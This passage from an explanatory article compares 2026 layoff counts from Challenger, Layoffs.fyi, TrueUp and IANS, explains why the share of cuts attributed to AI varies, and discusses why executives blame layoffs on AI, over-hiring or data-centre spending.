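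Two other counts are higher. The job site TrueUp had counted 196,349 job cuts by October 23, though Gonzales (2026) warns in *Tech Layoffs 2026* that this includes cuts companies had announced but not completed. IANS's *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (2026) puts the worldwide total at more than 163,000 as of August.

| Count | Scope | 2026 total | Cuts linked to AI |
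|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, to end of November | US employers, all industries | 692,510 | 142,393 (21%) |
| Layoffs.fyi, to early September | technology companies worldwide | 123,305 | separate tracker |
| TrueUp, to October 23 | technology companies | 196,349 | – |
| Count reported by IANS, to early August | technology companies worldwide | 163,427 | 91,215 (56%) |

The 21% and 56% shares can both be accurate. Technology companies cited AI more than most employers did for much of the year, so a count limited to technology companies should show a higher share.

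Monthly figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas are a poor measure of how much work AI is taking over. The firm's *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) shows the share of cuts attributed to AI rising from 7% in January to 40% in May, then falling to about 3% in October and rising to 28% in November. The October drop does not mean that AI tools became less capable, because a few large employers' announcements, and how they word them, can move the share that much.

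In January, for example, Challenger attributed 7% of 108,435 job cuts to AI. That is about 7,600, fewer than half of the 16,000 in Amazon's round that month. If Challenger counted Amazon's round in January, it must have listed at least part of it under another reason. That would be consistent with Amazon's memo, which did not mention AI. Adding all 16,000 to the AI total could have raised AI's share for the month to about 22%.

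Announcements also cover very different periods, and some announced cuts never happen. Procter & Gamble has said it will cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and Blumenfeld mentions the plan in the figures for November 2026. CME Group (2026) advises caution with Challenger's numbers because they don't separate layoffs due soon from later ones.

WARN notices are closer to actual dismissals. Under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, American employers with at least 100 full-time workers must generally give 60 days' notice before closing a site with 50 or more jobs. The same applies if they lay off 500 or more people at one site, or 50 to 499 people who make up at least a third of its staff. A company that dismisses 40 people at each of 20 offices may owe no federal notice, though some states have stricter rules.

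The law does not cover foreign offices, where Oracle has most of its employees. *The Layoffs List of 2026* (2026) notes that the notices often repeat cuts a company has already announced. Adding them to press totals therefore counts people twice. But the notices generally list the job titles affected, which makes them one of the few public ways to check whether managers or engineers are losing their jobs.

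Neither Challenger nor Layoffs.fyi counts cuts made to fund AI spending separately. Challenger's May report has 24 categories of reasons, including tariffs and avian flu, but only one for AI, "Artificial Intelligence". It has no category for over-hiring, so if a company admitted to over-hiring, its cuts would probably be counted under restructuring or cost-cutting. Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker* combines three motives: funding AI investment, replacing people with AI, and responding to disruption that AI has caused in a company's market. He accepts explanations from the press as well as from the company.

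In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for April, Andy Challenger said that technology companies were moving the money for the jobs they cut into AI, whether or not AI was taking over the work. His firm's statistics can't show how many of the cuts involved AI taking over the work.

### Why executives choose one explanation

Executives who say AI has made people more productive make their company sound ahead of its competitors, while admitting to over-hiring means admitting a mistake, often their own. Founder Reports cites a survey in which nearly six in ten companies admitted presenting layoffs or hiring slowdowns as driven by AI when the real reason was financial. Riemer writes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calls this "AI washing". Altman has an interest too, since companies that do this blame products like his for unpopular decisions.

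Companies that sell AI have a further reason to say it saves labor, because their own layoffs can then serve as advertising. Amazon's denial of a connection between AI and its layoffs is somewhat more credible because it sells AI services. But companies also have reasons to deny a connection. The Financial Times found that shares of technology companies did worse after layoffs attributed to AI, and talk of replacement can frighten the employees a company wants to keep.

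When a company says that layoffs pay for data centers, it tells staff that it could have afforded to keep them and preferred to buy computers. But it also shows shareholders that it is watching expenses, and it doesn't have to prove that its AI tools work. For Meta, which had a profit target to meet and no cloud business to justify its spending, this may have been the easiest explanation to defend.

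The explanations also account for different aspects of the same layoff. Capital spending can determine how much a company wants to save, and past hiring can determine where it has people to spare. Because of AI tools, a manager may decide that a team of eight can be cut to six, and a plan to remove management layers may be the reason one of the two who leave is a supervisor.

When a layoff depends on both AI spending and over-hiring, it makes no sense to assign a percentage of the cuts to each. Suppose a company cuts 1,000 surplus employees to help fund AI spending. It would have kept them if it had had plenty of money, and it would have borrowed the money if it had had no surplus employees. All 1,000 cuts depend on both causes, so a tracker that lists each cut under a single reason leaves out the other.
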